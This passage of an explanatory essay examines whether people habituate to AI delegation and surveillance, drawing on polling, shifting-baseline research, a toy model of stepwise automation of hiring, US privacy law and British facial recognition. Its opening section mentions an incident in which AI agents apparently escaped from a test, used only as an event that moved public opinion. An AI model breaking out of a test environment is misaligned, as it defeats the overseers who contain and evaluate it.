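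A yearly survey could easily miss the reaction. Suppose the break-in raised the share of concerned Americans from 52% to 60%, and half of what remained of the increase wore off each month. The increase would be down to four points after one month and two after two. Two surveys of Pew's size can reliably detect a difference of about 2.5 points, so a pollster would have to ask within about seven weeks of the break-in. By the following June, the survey would show 52% again.

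The nearest comparison is the rise in fear of self-driving cars in 2018. Within weeks of the death in Arizona, 73% of drivers were afraid, and a year later 71% still were. Dishabituation in the laboratory usually wears off faster than that. A rise in fear would be likely to last if the death had taught people something about the cars, or if further crashes had kept reminding them. By 2022 the share who said they were afraid was much lower, but so many people said neither that they were afraid nor that they weren't that it is hard to know how much of the fear had gone.

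Pollsters could try to distinguish a revived objection from a new one by asking about something the incident gave people little reason to reconsider, such as automated hiring. The break-in is direct evidence that agents can escape from a test, but it is almost no evidence about whether software ranks job applicants fairly. If objections to automated hiring also rose in August and then faded, that would look more like dishabituation. This method would still be imperfect, because someone could reasonably conclude from the break-in that AI companies are less careful than they had thought, and so trust all AI products less.

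### What a panel would add

All of the long series described here are repeated cross-sections, meaning that each wave surveys the population at one time and the published results compare the waves. Habituation happens within a person, so comparing populations can miss it. Suppose 520 people in a town of 1,000 are concerned about AI. Over a year, 100 of them get used to it and stop worrying, while 100 people who weren't concerned lose work to AI and start worrying. The town's figure is 52% both times, although a tenth of its people have habituated.

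Polls can also show a shift in an age group's opinion because its membership has changed. In Pew's figures, concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% to 47% over three years. In that time, about a fifth of the group turned 65 and left, while people in their late forties joined. Concern in 2023 was about 60% among those leaving and about 48% among those joining, so this turnover would lower the group's figure by more than two points even if nobody changed their opinion. Most of the fall therefore needs another explanation, though turnover could account for a smaller change entirely.

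Gnambs and Appel acknowledge that their data have this limit because Eurobarometer interviewed different people each time. They recommend a panel, in which researchers question the same people repeatedly. Pew already recruits its respondents from a standing panel, so it might be able to follow some of them from year to year, though its published tables give only totals for each wave.

For this purpose, a panel survey should repeatedly ask people about one delegated decision, such as automated screening of job applications. It should record whether they object to it, how often they encounter it, what they know about its results, and whether they think they could refuse it. The applicant at the recruiter's company would keep objecting and saying that she could not refuse. If another person's objection faded, her other answers would help show whether she had seen good results or had only encountered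 the software more often.

Panel surveys can mislead too, because people drop out, and those who care least about AI may be the first to leave. Answering the same question every few months can also change how people think about the issue, either because it keeps reminding them of it or because they get used to the question. People whose objections are already weakening may choose to use AI more, which would make it look as though use had weakened their objections.

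A company with many offices could introduce a system in random order, so that differences between offices could not come from the keenest ones volunteering first. For example, it could give hiring software to a random half of its offices this year and the other half next year, and survey recruiters in both halves before and after. To separate habituation from learning, it would also have to give some offices, but not others, accurate reports on the candidates the software rejected.

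## Whether gradual change shifts people's sense of what is normal

The long-running polls on AI don't follow the same people from year to year, so they can't directly show whether anyone's sense of what is normal has changed. Researchers have tested this more directly in other areas. Some have compared people's accounts of birds, fish and winters with records of what happened, and others have gradually changed what people saw on a screen.

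"Normal" can mean what people expect or what they find acceptable. A commuter whose train is late every morning comes to expect the delay, but may still think the train should run on time. Most of the research measures expectations. The claim about AI also requires evidence about what people find acceptable, because a recruiter who expects the Friday report may still mind it.

### Two kinds of amnesia

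In 2009 the conservation scientist Sarah Papworth and colleagues distinguished two ways a baseline can shift. In generational amnesia, younger people don't know what things were like before their time. In personal amnesia, people forget what they saw themselves and believe things were always as they are now. At the recruiter's company, someone who joined in the fourth year would have generational amnesia. Someone who had been there from the start but now thought the software had always sent the invitations would have personal amnesia.

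Researchers need an independent record of the change to detect either kind. If a young farmer says rainfall hasn't changed and her grandfather says it has halved, she may not know how much it used to rain, or he may be exaggerating. In Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* (2009), a member of Papworth's team warns that memories can warp over time and so can't replace long-term monitoring.

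Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, surveyed the British public about several bird species and found evidence of generational amnesia. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020), only a few participants showed personal amnesia, judging present numbers well but remembering no change. For the house sparrow and the tree pipit, older participants knew more about the decline and were also more likely to support conservation. People who worry about shifting baselines would predict that link, though older people may care more about birds for other reasons.

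Generational differences in how people perceive the environment seem to be common. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies from 30 countries, with 77 measures of how these perceptions varied with age or experience. Of the 64 that pointed clearly in one direction, 55 (86%) showed older people with higher baselines, meaning they compared the present with a healthier environment or saw more decline.

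This evidence is weaker than it looks. Soga and Gaston counted only the direction of each result, so tiny and huge differences had equal weight. They gave the studies an average quality score of 2 out of 5, and they suspect that some fisheries studies that found no clear age difference were never published. Some studies asked people only how much they thought conditions had changed. A 70-year-old fisherman has lived through more change than a 25-year-old, so they could give different answers even if both remembered perfectly.

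Some studies have found no shift. *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome* examined environmental managers' views of six bird species. The managers' experience had no significant effect on how abundant they thought the birds were, had been at their peak, or should be. The differences were too small to matter much in practice, even if a larger study confirmed them.

In *Forest Degradation as a Potential Driver of Shifting Baseline Syndrome*, Fernandes da Silva, Centeno-Alvarado and colleagues (2026) interviewed people in two Brazilian communities, one beside a badly degraded forest and one beside a protected forest. About 200 residents said whether each of ten medicinal trees and shrubs had become more or less available since their childhood or since they first used it. Perceptions of change were fairly stable across age groups, although the team had expected the generations to disagree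 most beside the degraded forest. The researchers also mapped who had taught whom about the plants, because older people can pass on a baseline that younger people never experienced.

A company can lose that protection quickly. If a quarter of its recruiters leave each year, only about 32% of the original group remains after four years. New recruiters could ask those who remain how hiring used to work, but only if it occurs to them that it was once different.

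### Weather that people stop mentioning

Baselines can also shift much faster than one generation replaces another. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, analysed 2.18 billion tweets posted by 12.8 million users in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they counted the tweets containing weather words and compared the count with how far the temperature was from the 1981–1990 average for that place and time of year.

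Some places and seasons had warmed or cooled more than others since the 1980s, so the researchers could check whether people who had been through several unusually cold Februaries still remarked on another one. Their analysis included 15 years of each county's temperatures and controlled for rain, cloud, humidity and the number of Twitter users.

At first, people commented more when the cold part of the year was unusually cold and when hot, humid weather was unusually hot. But after about five consecutive years of the same unusual cold, they no longer found it remarkable. They got used to unusual heat even sooner, although that estimate is less precise.

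From this pattern, Moore and colleagues worked out the baseline people seemed to be using. It is a weighted average of the temperatures from two to eight years earlier:

B(y) = w₂T(y−2) + w₃T(y−3) + … + w₈T(y−8)

Here B(y) is the baseline in year y, T is the temperature at that time of year, and the weights w add up to 1. Temperatures from two to four years earlier get the most weight.

Suppose a town warms by 0.05 °C every year, and its people's baseline lies on average four years back. The weather will always seem about 0.2 °C warmer than normal to them, even after 80 years, when the town is 4 °C warmer than at the start. When the researchers applied their own baseline to 40 high-emissions climate simulations, the weather was cooler than people would expect in 26% of years this century, despite the large overall warming.

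To test whether people stop mentioning unusual weather because it no longer bothers them, the researchers measured how positive or negative the language was in tweets that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made these tweets more negative after five to ten years of exposure, long after people had stopped commenting on the temperatures.

People had come to expect the weather but minded it as much as before, so counting only their remarks about it would have wrongly suggested that they had adapted. Similarly, a company that gets fewer complaints about its hiring software each year can't infer that its staff have come to accept it, or even that they are resigned to it. They may complain less simply because the software is no longer new to them.

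This is partly reassuring for people who worry about habituation, because surveys can still detect a dislike that persists. But politicians and managers tend to act on problems people talk about, so a dislike nobody mentions may have little effect.

The study compared places rather than following individuals, and scoring a tweet's words by computer is a crude way to measure mood. News coverage could also have influenced what people found worth mentioning, though news organizations sent less than 5% of the tweets in a sample. Moore and colleagues caution that their results cover only average temperatures. Storms, floods and wildfires may stay remarkable for longer.

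### An illustration of how small steps can avoid objection

A simple model shows how a moving baseline could lead people to accept a large change. The numbers are invented, since nobody has measured them for AI.

Suppose the recruiter's software makes none of the company's hiring decisions at first, and its share rises by s percentage points each month. After each rise, the staff compare the new share with their baseline, which starts at zero. They object if the gap exceeds T. The baseline then moves a fraction a of the way to the new share.

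Each month, the software's share rises by s and the baseline catches up by a × gap. The gap therefore grows quickly at first, then levels off towards s/a, where the two amounts are equal. After n months, the gap is (s/a) × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ).

Let a be 0.25 and T be 10 points. The table shows the gap after each rise, with a fixed baseline for comparison.

| Month | Steps of 2, moving baseline | Steps of 3, moving baseline | Steps of 2, fixed baseline |
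| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 6 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 8.2 | 8 |
| 5 | 6.1 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 6 | 6.6 | 9.9 | 12 |
| 7 | 6.9 | 10.4 | 14 |

With steps of 2 points, the gap tends towards 8 and never reaches 10, so the software could take over every hiring decision in 50 months without anyone objecting. With steps of 3, the gap tends towards 12, and the staff object at the seventh step. If they kept judging the software against their original baseline, they would object at the sixth step even with steps of 2. The largest step they would never object to is a × T, or 2.5 points.

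An objection may delay the company only briefly. If the staff object at the seventh step of 3 and the company skips a month in response, the baseline keeps moving during that month. The next step of 3 then leaves a gap of only about 8.9 points, and nobody objects.

These results depend heavily on how fast the baseline moves. If it closed only a tenth of the gap each month, a person facing steps of 2 would object at the seventh step.

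The same average gap can arise when no individual's baseline moves. Suppose each recruiter always judges the software against the first arrangement they knew, but a quarter of the staff, chosen at random, leave each month and their replacements take the current arrangement as normal. The average baseline then closes a quarter of the gap every month, as before. But with increases of 2, anyone who has seen at least six of them still objects, and in the long run these people make up about 24% of the staff. So under generational amnesia some people can still say how much has changed, which may not be true under personal amnesia.

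### Pennies in a jar

The model assumes that people will accept a change made in small steps even if they would stop the same change made all at once. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reported experiments that seemed to show this.

In the first experiment, 76 people saw photographs of a jar holding about $10 in pennies, each with an estimate of the amount. They could approve an estimate by signing a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the truth, and they earned 4% of every estimate they approved. In an average of one round out of ten, a computer checked the estimate and fined them $5 if they had approved one outside that range. Approving a $14 estimate therefore earned 56 cents and brought an average fine of 50 cents, so participants had only a small incentive to approve it.

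Half of the participants saw estimates that were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. The other half saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round to the same level. Both groups then judged the same six inflated estimates. The gradual group approved 52% of them and the abrupt group 24%.

Even the abrupt group became more willing to approve inflated estimates, with 3% of its members accepting the first and 37% accepting the sixth. In a second experiment, the researchers asked 74 people to make their own estimates after twelve rounds of approving other people's. The gradual group's average was $11.14 and the abrupt group's was $10.23. The gradual group had apparently come to believe that the jars held more, although much less than $14.

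These experiments should now carry little weight. A direct replication of one of the studies, in which Bazerman took part, did not confirm the original result. In February 2025 he wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors report who handled the data in their joint papers, that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims". He also reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he had never had access to the raw data.

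Research on people's own dishonesty is inconclusive. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes an experiment in which people cheated at twice the rate when their opportunities to cheat started small and grew. But Jacobs's *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior* reports four experiments in which people were more likely to turn to corruption abruptly than gradually. In any case, a manager who accepts a vendor's updates is judging someone else's proposal, which is closer to approving estimates of pennies than to cheating.

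### How common a thing is, and what counts as an instance of it

People's concepts can shift as well as their expectations. In the best-known experiments on this, participants saw 1,000 coloured dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and judged whether each was blue (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018, *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*). For some participants, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

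People's judgements shifted even when they were warned about the change or offered money to stay consistent. The same pattern appeared in more complex judgements. When threatening faces became rare, people saw more neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, people acting as an ethics board rejected more ambiguous proposals.

These results concern things becoming rarer, whereas delegated decisions are becoming more common. Levari and colleagues tested an increase only once, with 22 people and coloured dots. As the share of dots from the blue half rose from 6% to 50%, people became less likely to call an in-between dot blue. If judgements about AI work the same way, people who see software making more and more decisions would call only increasingly extreme cases "too much". Automatic invitations might seem like too much in the second year but unremarkable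 once many companies also use automatic rejections.

The main result suggests that if a government banned the most alarming uses of AI and those uses became rare, people might start objecting to milder ones they had previously let pass.

In another of these experiments, the share of blue dots fell gradually for some participants and all at once for others, and the two groups' judgements shifted by about the same amount. This suggests that small steps are not especially effective, and that people's concepts depend on how common something has become rather than how quickly it changed. But the experiment divided 37 people among three conditions, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

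Later studies suggest that the effect is real but depends on the circumstances. Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024), in *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, gave 138 students 240 short descriptions of people's behaviour and asked whether the behaviour was a sign of mental illness. As clear cases became rare, students counted more of the other descriptions as illness. The effect was small, and a study of this size would detect it only about 65% of the time. The researchers leave the effect of symptoms becoming more common to future work.

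Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), point out that the effect appears in judgements of women's bodies but not men's, so what people have already learned about a subject may matter. When people search images for targets, they usually miss a larger share of them as the targets become rarer, which is the opposite of what happened with the dots. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that whether people receive feedback on their answers is critical to which way their judgements shift. The recruiter hears nothing about the applicants the software wrongly rejects, so in this respect the job resembles the dot experiment.

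One explanation for the shift is that people judge each item partly by its rank among the others they have seen. Suppose a manager knows of ten hiring systems, and hers is the fifth most automated. If she then hears about five others that are more automated than hers, hers becomes the tenth most automated of fifteen, and may seem less extreme although it hasn't changed. She could hear about all five in one afternoon at a trade fair, so this kind of shift can happen without habituation.

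### Lakes that stop freezing

If people overlook gradual change, presenting the same trend differently might make it easier to see. Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in experiments with 799 people, reported in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*. Some participants saw a graph of a town's winter temperatures over the years, while others saw a record of whether the town's lake had frozen each winter. The researchers matched the two sets of data so that the trend was equally strong in both.

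People who saw the lake record thought climate change had affected the town more than people who saw the temperature record did, by 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person from the lake group would give a higher rating than one from the temperature group about 61% of the time. According to *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' own account of the project, the lake group also thought the temperature had changed more, although they had seen no temperatures.

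A yes-or-no record can make a gradual trend look like a sudden break. The idea came partly from Lake Carnegie in Princeton, New Jersey, where residents used to skate and had noticed that the lake hadn't frozen for several years in a row. In follow-up experiments with 398 people, those who saw yes-or-no data were more likely to report a sudden shift, and they agreed more about when it had happened.

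This supports the idea that people underrate a change when they see no clear break in it. But the lake record worked partly by creating the illusion of a break in a gradual trend, so it is hard to say which group judged the change more accurately. The researchers acknowledge that losing an ice rink may also upset people more than a warmer average does. They did not test whether the lake record made anyone more willing to act.

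A company could keep a similar record of delegation by noting, for every applicant, whether a person read the application before the company rejected it. People can recognize the change when no one read it, but they easily overlook a gradual one, such as a drop in average review time from 55 seconds to 40. The company could then compare later years with a fixed record.

### From birds, weather and pennies to delegated decisions

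The bird and fish studies apply fairly directly to workplaces, where staff come and go. In one way, the problem should be easier to solve with software than with fish stocks. Nobody counted the fish in the sea three centuries ago, but a company can keep every version of its settings and look up when the software began rejecting people.

Delegation differs from these cases because people disagree about whether more of it is worse. Nearly everyone who learned how many fish there used to be would regard the decline as a loss. If the recruiter saw a chart of everything the software had taken over in four years, they might be appalled or glad to have their afternoons free. The baseline studies suggest that people lose track of the total change, but they don't show that people would object if reminded of it.

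Complaining about hiring software might get it changed, while complaining about the weather can't change the weather, so the recruiter's silence is somewhat better evidence of contentment than the silence of people on Twitter. But a vendor can also watch how its customers react and choose the size of the next update accordingly. In the model, a vendor that knew the staff's limits would raise the software's share by just under 2.5 points a month.

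Weather is also a widely shared experience, but applicants who encounter a company's hiring software only once could form a sense of what is normal only from similar systems elsewhere or from hearing about them.

Two studies come closer to delegated decisions. *DoubleAgents* (2025) describes a system that plans schedules and sends emails for its users. Their average comfort with letting it handle planning tasks rose from about 5 to about 6.5 on a 7-point scale as they used it. They attributed the increase to its behaviour becoming more predictable, which sounds more like learning than habituation. Comfort rose strongly for first-contact emails, which are fairly formulaic, but didn't change significantly for emails that clarified something.

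The other study gives more cause for concern. *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (2026) reports an experiment by K. Bauer and colleagues in which people made repeated decisions with help from a machine-learning system. Over the rounds, they became less likely to override its incorrect predictions. When the researchers removed the system without warning, these people did worse than a group that had never had it. But the system's role stayed the same, so the experiment tested repeated use, not a gradual increase in what the system was allowed to do.

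This question gets harder to study the longer researchers wait. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno argue that researchers can't treat human norms as a fixed standard for judging AI, because the tools people use to make decisions also shape those norms. To learn how people feel about automated rejection before they get used to it, researchers need to ask while such people are still easy to find.

An experiment could directly test the effect of small steps by adapting the design of the penny study. Two groups of recruiters would use hiring software for eight weeks. In one group, the software would gain a new power each week until the sixth, when it would choose and reject applicants on its own. In the other, it would only rank applicants for five weeks and then gain all the other powers at once. For the last three weeks, the software would have the same powers in both groups, and the recruiters would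 say whether they wanted to keep this arrangement. Half of each group would need software that made noticeably worse choices, to show whether recruiters who accepted the arrangement were responding to its quality.

Researchers would need about 100 recruiters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the lake experiments. They would need more recruiters to test whether the effect of small steps depended on the software's quality.

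## What surveillance shows about getting used to intrusion

The proposed experiment with recruiters would last eight weeks, whereas surveillance has been spreading for decades. Legal scholars who study surveillance ask whether people put up with intrusions they would have rejected if they had all come at once, which is very close to the question about AI. Surveillance is the best-documented precedent for gradual delegation, although the record covers cameras, court cases and opinion polls much better than it covers habituation.

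### Nicks and chops

In *Privacy Nicks*, Hartzog and colleagues sort new uses of surveillance technology by their immediate risk of harm. A "nick" lets someone learn or use more information about people but carries little immediate risk, while a "chop" carries a significant, immediate and unreasonable risk.

Their main example of a chop is Clearview AI, a company that gathered more than three billion images of faces from the internet and let police search them. Until the New York Times exposed it in January 2020, most people had no idea that police could so easily find out a stranger's name from a photograph. Amazon's Ring doorbells, which film whoever comes near the door, are closer to a nick. Amazon sold nearly 400,000 of them in December 2019, but each added only one camera to a world that already had cameras in shops and banks.

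Hartzog and colleagues suggest asking how much a technology lowers the cost of surveillance, how far it breaks with existing norms, how much power it gives the watchers and how many people it affects. If the answer to any of these is "not much", the technology may be a nick. Ring doorbells made filming the street cheap, gave police a new source of footage and spread to millions of customers, so by this test they are a nick mainly because they didn't shock anyone. This is a problem for the theory, because if a lack of protest helps to make something a nick, the lack of protest against nicks is no evidence that people have got used to surveillance.

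On this theory, nicks get people used to losing some privacy, so people resist the next chop less. Once they treat that chop as normal, new nicks can go further than the old ones could. Apple's Face ID, which has unlocked iPhones since 2017, might be an early step in such a sequence. It keeps the face data on the phone, so it hardly reduces anyone's privacy. But someone who lets her phone scan her face dozens of times a day might object less when a shop or a police force wants to scan it too. Researchers would have to test whether habituation carries over that far, since people choose to use Face ID but not to have police check their faces in a crowd.

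Resistance to smart glasses does seem to have faded. Google Glass, which had a built-in camera, provoked a backlash in 2013, while the camera glasses that Meta later made with Ray-Ban met much less hostility. However, the newer glasses also look more like ordinary sunglasses, which may explain part of the difference. The facial recognition company Clearview fits the habituation theory less well. It appeared after years of small privacy intrusions, yet Facebook and Twitter sent it cease-and-desist letters and Canada's privacy commissioner called its activities illegal. The company still kept growing, and claimed to have ten billion images by October 2021.

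### Why small intrusions escape the law

Suppose forty houses on a woman's walk to the station have camera doorbells. Hartzog and colleagues describe three tendencies in American privacy law that would leave her little basis for a lawsuit.

Judges usually expect someone who sues to show an injury such as lost money or serious distress, and finding doorbell cameras creepy is not enough. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court required a concrete harm even where Congress had given people a right to sue without one.

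Courts are also quick to find that people have waived their privacy. In 1983 the US Supreme Court held that a driver on public roads cannot reasonably expect his movements to be private. In 1988 it held that police may search rubbish left at the kerb, because animals, children and snoops could get at it anyway. By the same reasoning, a woman walking down the street has given up her privacy. Companies rely on a similar idea when they ask people to click "I agree".

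The third habit is to look only at the immediate effect of one act on one person. Each doorbell shows its owner who passed one house, but together the forty could show when the woman leaves for work, who walks with her and which nights she doesn't come home. No single owner has done anything a court would stop, and each agreed to the camera without having to consider her.

A rejected job applicant is in much the same position. She can't easily prove that the software harmed her, she ticked a box to apply, and each update to the software was small.

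### When protection depends on what people expect

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), federal agents had listened in on calls from a public telephone booth. Since that case, judges have asked whether the person being monitored expected privacy and whether society accepts that expectation as reasonable.

This could create a feedback loop. As people get used to a kind of surveillance, it seems less reasonable to expect to be free of it. Police may then use it without a warrant, which makes it more common and lowers people's expectations of privacy further. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that police had searched a house when they pointed a thermal imager at it to look for marijuana plants, partly because such devices were not "in general public use". Justice Stevens objected in his dissent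 that this protection would disappear as the devices spread, just when the threat to privacy was growing.

The loop depends on whether "expecting" privacy means predicting it or being entitled to it. Winston Smith, in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, keeps a diary although he knows the police will probably find it. He is entitled to privacy even though he doesn't predict that he'll have it. If judges asked only what people are entitled to, surveillance could become universal without weakening anyone's legal protection. The legal scholar Anthony Amsterdam pointed out in 1974 that the test can't be what people predict, since a government could make everyone expect surveillance by announcing on television every half hour that it was watching them.

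In practice, judges seldom consider what the suspect expected. They look at social norms, which can drift too. In *Social Norms in Fourth Amendment Law*, Tokson and Waldman (2021) argue that courts tend to put off ruling on a new technology until the norms around it settle, and that companies with an interest in collecting data shape those norms in the meantime. Courts also compare a new practice with the last one they allowed. In 2008, for example, an appeals court let agents monitor a suspect's email and internet traffic because an earlier case had let them record the numbers a suspect dialled. This kind of reasoning can shift the baseline for acceptable surveillance even if no judge has personally got used to the intrusion.

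Something similar could happen with AI, because liability for negligence depends on whether someone took reasonable care. If nearly every employer lets software reject job applications that no person has read, a judge may be more inclined to find the practice reasonable. But judges don't have to defer to custom. In 1932 an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios, even though most owners didn't supply radios.

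### Courts that restore the balance

The law professor Orin Kerr offers a more optimistic account, called "equilibrium adjustment". He argues that courts strengthen Fourth Amendment protection when a new technology significantly expands police power, and loosen it when a technology makes police work harder, to restore the earlier balance. If Kerr is right, judges measure each change against a fairly fixed baseline, and the public's growing tolerance matters much less.

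The Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie v. United States* on June 29, 2026 supports him. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026) explains that police investigating a 2019 credit union robbery identified Okello Chatrie with a geofence warrant, which police use to find out from a company such as Google which phones were in a certain area at a certain time. Chief Justice Roberts raised the waiver argument at the hearing, asking why people should expect their location to stay private if they already share it with companies (Washington Examiner, *John Roberts questions ‘expectation of privacy’ for voluntarily shared location data*, 2026). The Court rejected that argument by six votes to three. Justice Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (Philadelphia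 Inquirer, 2026).

Carrying a phone that records your location had become completely normal, and Kagan treated this as a reason to protect people, whereas the feedback loop would have led one to expect the opposite result. The Court also extended protection to smaller intrusions. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that a 2018 ruling had covered days or months of location records, while *Chatrie* concerned a few hours.

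Hartzog and colleagues, who wrote before *Chatrie*, think courts cannot restore the balance under current law. The case also gives them some support, because the ruling came seven years after the robbery and limits what the police may do but not what companies may collect. It also left a lower court to decide whether this warrant was reasonable, so police may be able to keep using geofence warrants. Kerr himself has advised the Supreme Court to wait until a new technology and its effects on society have stabilized. Waiting avoids premature rulings, but it also gives people, including judges, years to get used to the technology.

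### How stable people's expectations are

The loop works only if people's expectations change. *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity* (Kugler and Strahilevitz, 2017) used repeated surveys to test whether a court ruling could change them. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court had unanimously ruled that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they arrest. Immediately afterwards, people expected slightly more privacy for the contents of their phones, but only among the 40% who said they had heard of the ruling. The effect had disappeared a year later, and after two years expectations were still where they had been before the case.

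This is good evidence that rulings do little to shape expectations, but weaker evidence about the effects of exposure to surveillance, which the surveys did not vary. Still, expectations did not fall over those two years, so any erosion was too slow or too small for the surveys to detect.

People's answers can change much faster when they learn what others think. *Katz's Imperfect Circle* (2024) describes a survey and an experiment with 118 American adults in a single session. Learning about other people's views strongly influenced which expectations of privacy the participants considered reasonable. If that effect lasted, a report that most people don't mind being watched could lower expectations of privacy, even among people who had never encountered the surveillance. But a single session can't show whether the effect lasts, and the effect of *Riley* had worn off within a year.

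The researchers also raise the opposite worry, that courts might protect privacy too much. If judges forbid the police to use a technology while it still seems strange, the police may have to do without it long after everyone else finds it ordinary.

### How one step makes the next more likely

*Privacy Nicks* makes a slippery slope argument. Such arguments have a poor reputation because people often fail to explain why the first step should lead to the second. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh describes several ways this can happen, and he emphasizes on his blog that many of them don't involve changes in people's moral attitudes.

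One of these is cost. Suppose three members of a nine-member town council want cameras with facial recognition at almost any price, two would want them if they were cheap, and four are opposed on principle. A complete system costs £2 million, so the proposal gets three votes. The council later installs ordinary cameras to deter burglars. Adding facial recognition now costs only £50,000, and the proposal passes by five votes to four, although no member has got used to surveillance or changed their views.

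Other mechanisms do involve attitudes. Volokh argues that people may infer from a law's existence that the reasons behind it are probably sound. Someone who hears that police are allowed to scan crowds for murderers because safety matters more than privacy may accept the same reason when police want to scan for shoplifters. This resembles learning, and it is sensible if lawmakers thought carefully about the first law. Volokh suggests that judges may likewise defer to the policy views behind earlier rulings, even rulings that don't bind them, because they are reluctant to rely on their own moral judgement.

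People also tend to avoid whatever looks extreme. When a town has no cameras, ordinary cameras are the moderate option and facial recognition is the extreme one. If the town installs ordinary cameras and someone then proposes drones that follow suspects, facial recognition becomes the moderate option. Volokh makes this point about gun control, arguing that a total ban on handguns may look less drastic after a ban on small, cheap ones. The manager's hiring system similarly seemed less extreme once she had heard about five others.

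None of these changes requires repeated exposure. The closest to habituation is a strategy recommended by the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who wanted a complete ban on guns. Volokh quotes him as saying that the real purpose of banning assault weapons was to "desensitize the public" to regulation. That ban expired in 2004 after ten years, and no national handgun ban followed. A small step therefore doesn't reliably weaken resistance to the next one, even when some supporters hope it will.

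### Live facial recognition in Britain

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist of people the police want to find. If the software finds a likely match, an officer decides whether to stop the person. London's Metropolitan Police first tried it at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016, and South Wales Police started using it in 2017, although Parliament had passed no law specifically about it.

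Ed Bridges, a Cardiff man, took South Wales Police to court. He lost in the High Court in September 2019 but won on appeal in August 2020. According to POST, Parliament's science and technology office, because of the appeal ruling, forces have to tell the public when they use live facial recognition.

The technology continued to spread after the ruling. According to the government guide *Police use of facial recognition*, at least 13 forces have used it. Most deployments used vans, but from October 2025 to March 2026 the Metropolitan Police tested cameras on lampposts and similar structures in Croydon, south London. More than 470,000 people passed them, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), and police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports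 that crime in the area was 10.5% lower than a year earlier, but it gives no figures for similar areas without cameras.

The government began a public consultation on new rules in December 2025. Researchers at the University of Reading pointed out that ministers announced an increase from ten vans to 50 before the consultation closed in February. In June the Metropolitan Police said it would put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. The campaign group Big Brother Watch wanted the force to stop until Parliament had legislated. On November 4, ten years after the first trial, the Home Office promised a specific law, a code of practice and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against forces that break the rules.

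The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Public attitudes to facial recognition technology* (2019) found that the public knew little about the technology but supported limits on it. The Nuffield Foundation's *British public want restrictions on the use of facial recognition technology* summarizes the results. Later polling figures come from the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), the Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025), Policing Insight, and GB News' *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught*, which reports a poll paid for by a biometrics company.

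| Date | Source | Adults polled | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | Nuffield Foundation | 4,109 | 49% supported day-to-day police use with safeguards |
| November 2024 | Ada Lovelace Institute | 3,513 | 39% were concerned about police use |
| January 2025 | Home Office | 3,920 | 64% supported police use and 11% opposed it |
| January 2026 | Policing Insight | 1,001 | Almost 80% were comfortable with police searching for people on watchlists |
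| May 2026 | GB News | 2,000 | 57% saw live facial recognition as a step towards a surveillance state |

Much or all of the apparent rise in support, from 49% to 64% to almost 80%, could come from differences in the questions' wording rather than from people getting used to the cameras. Most of the pollsters asked about facial recognition in general, which includes checking a suspect's photograph after a crime. The Home Office notes that about 70% of people already supported its use in criminal investigations in 2019.

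The best comparison over time comes from two surveys by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, which asked about the same six uses of AI. The first, *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), questioned more than 4,000 adults in November 2022. By November 2024, people had become more concerned about these uses, but their views of the benefits had mostly stayed the same. The share who said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI had risen from 62% to 72%. People still saw more benefit than cause for concern in police use of facial recognition, although 57% of Black respondents were concerned.

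Few people had encountered police facial recognition often enough to get used to it. In the Home Office's survey, only 422 of the 3,920 respondents had seen or heard of police using it in their area. Of those 422, 29% mentioned police vans as a source, which is about 3% of the whole sample. Trust in the police mattered much more to support than such exposure did. Support was 81% among people who trusted the police completely and 30% among those who did not trust them at all.

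Knowing more about the technology did not reliably mean accepting it either. Men, people over 55, Black people, graduates and lesbian, gay and bisexual people were all more likely than others to have heard a fair amount about police use of it. All of these groups except the over-55s were also more likely to oppose it. Familiarity alone can't explain this pattern, though these groups may have had other reasons for their views, and hearing about a camera is different from walking past one every day.

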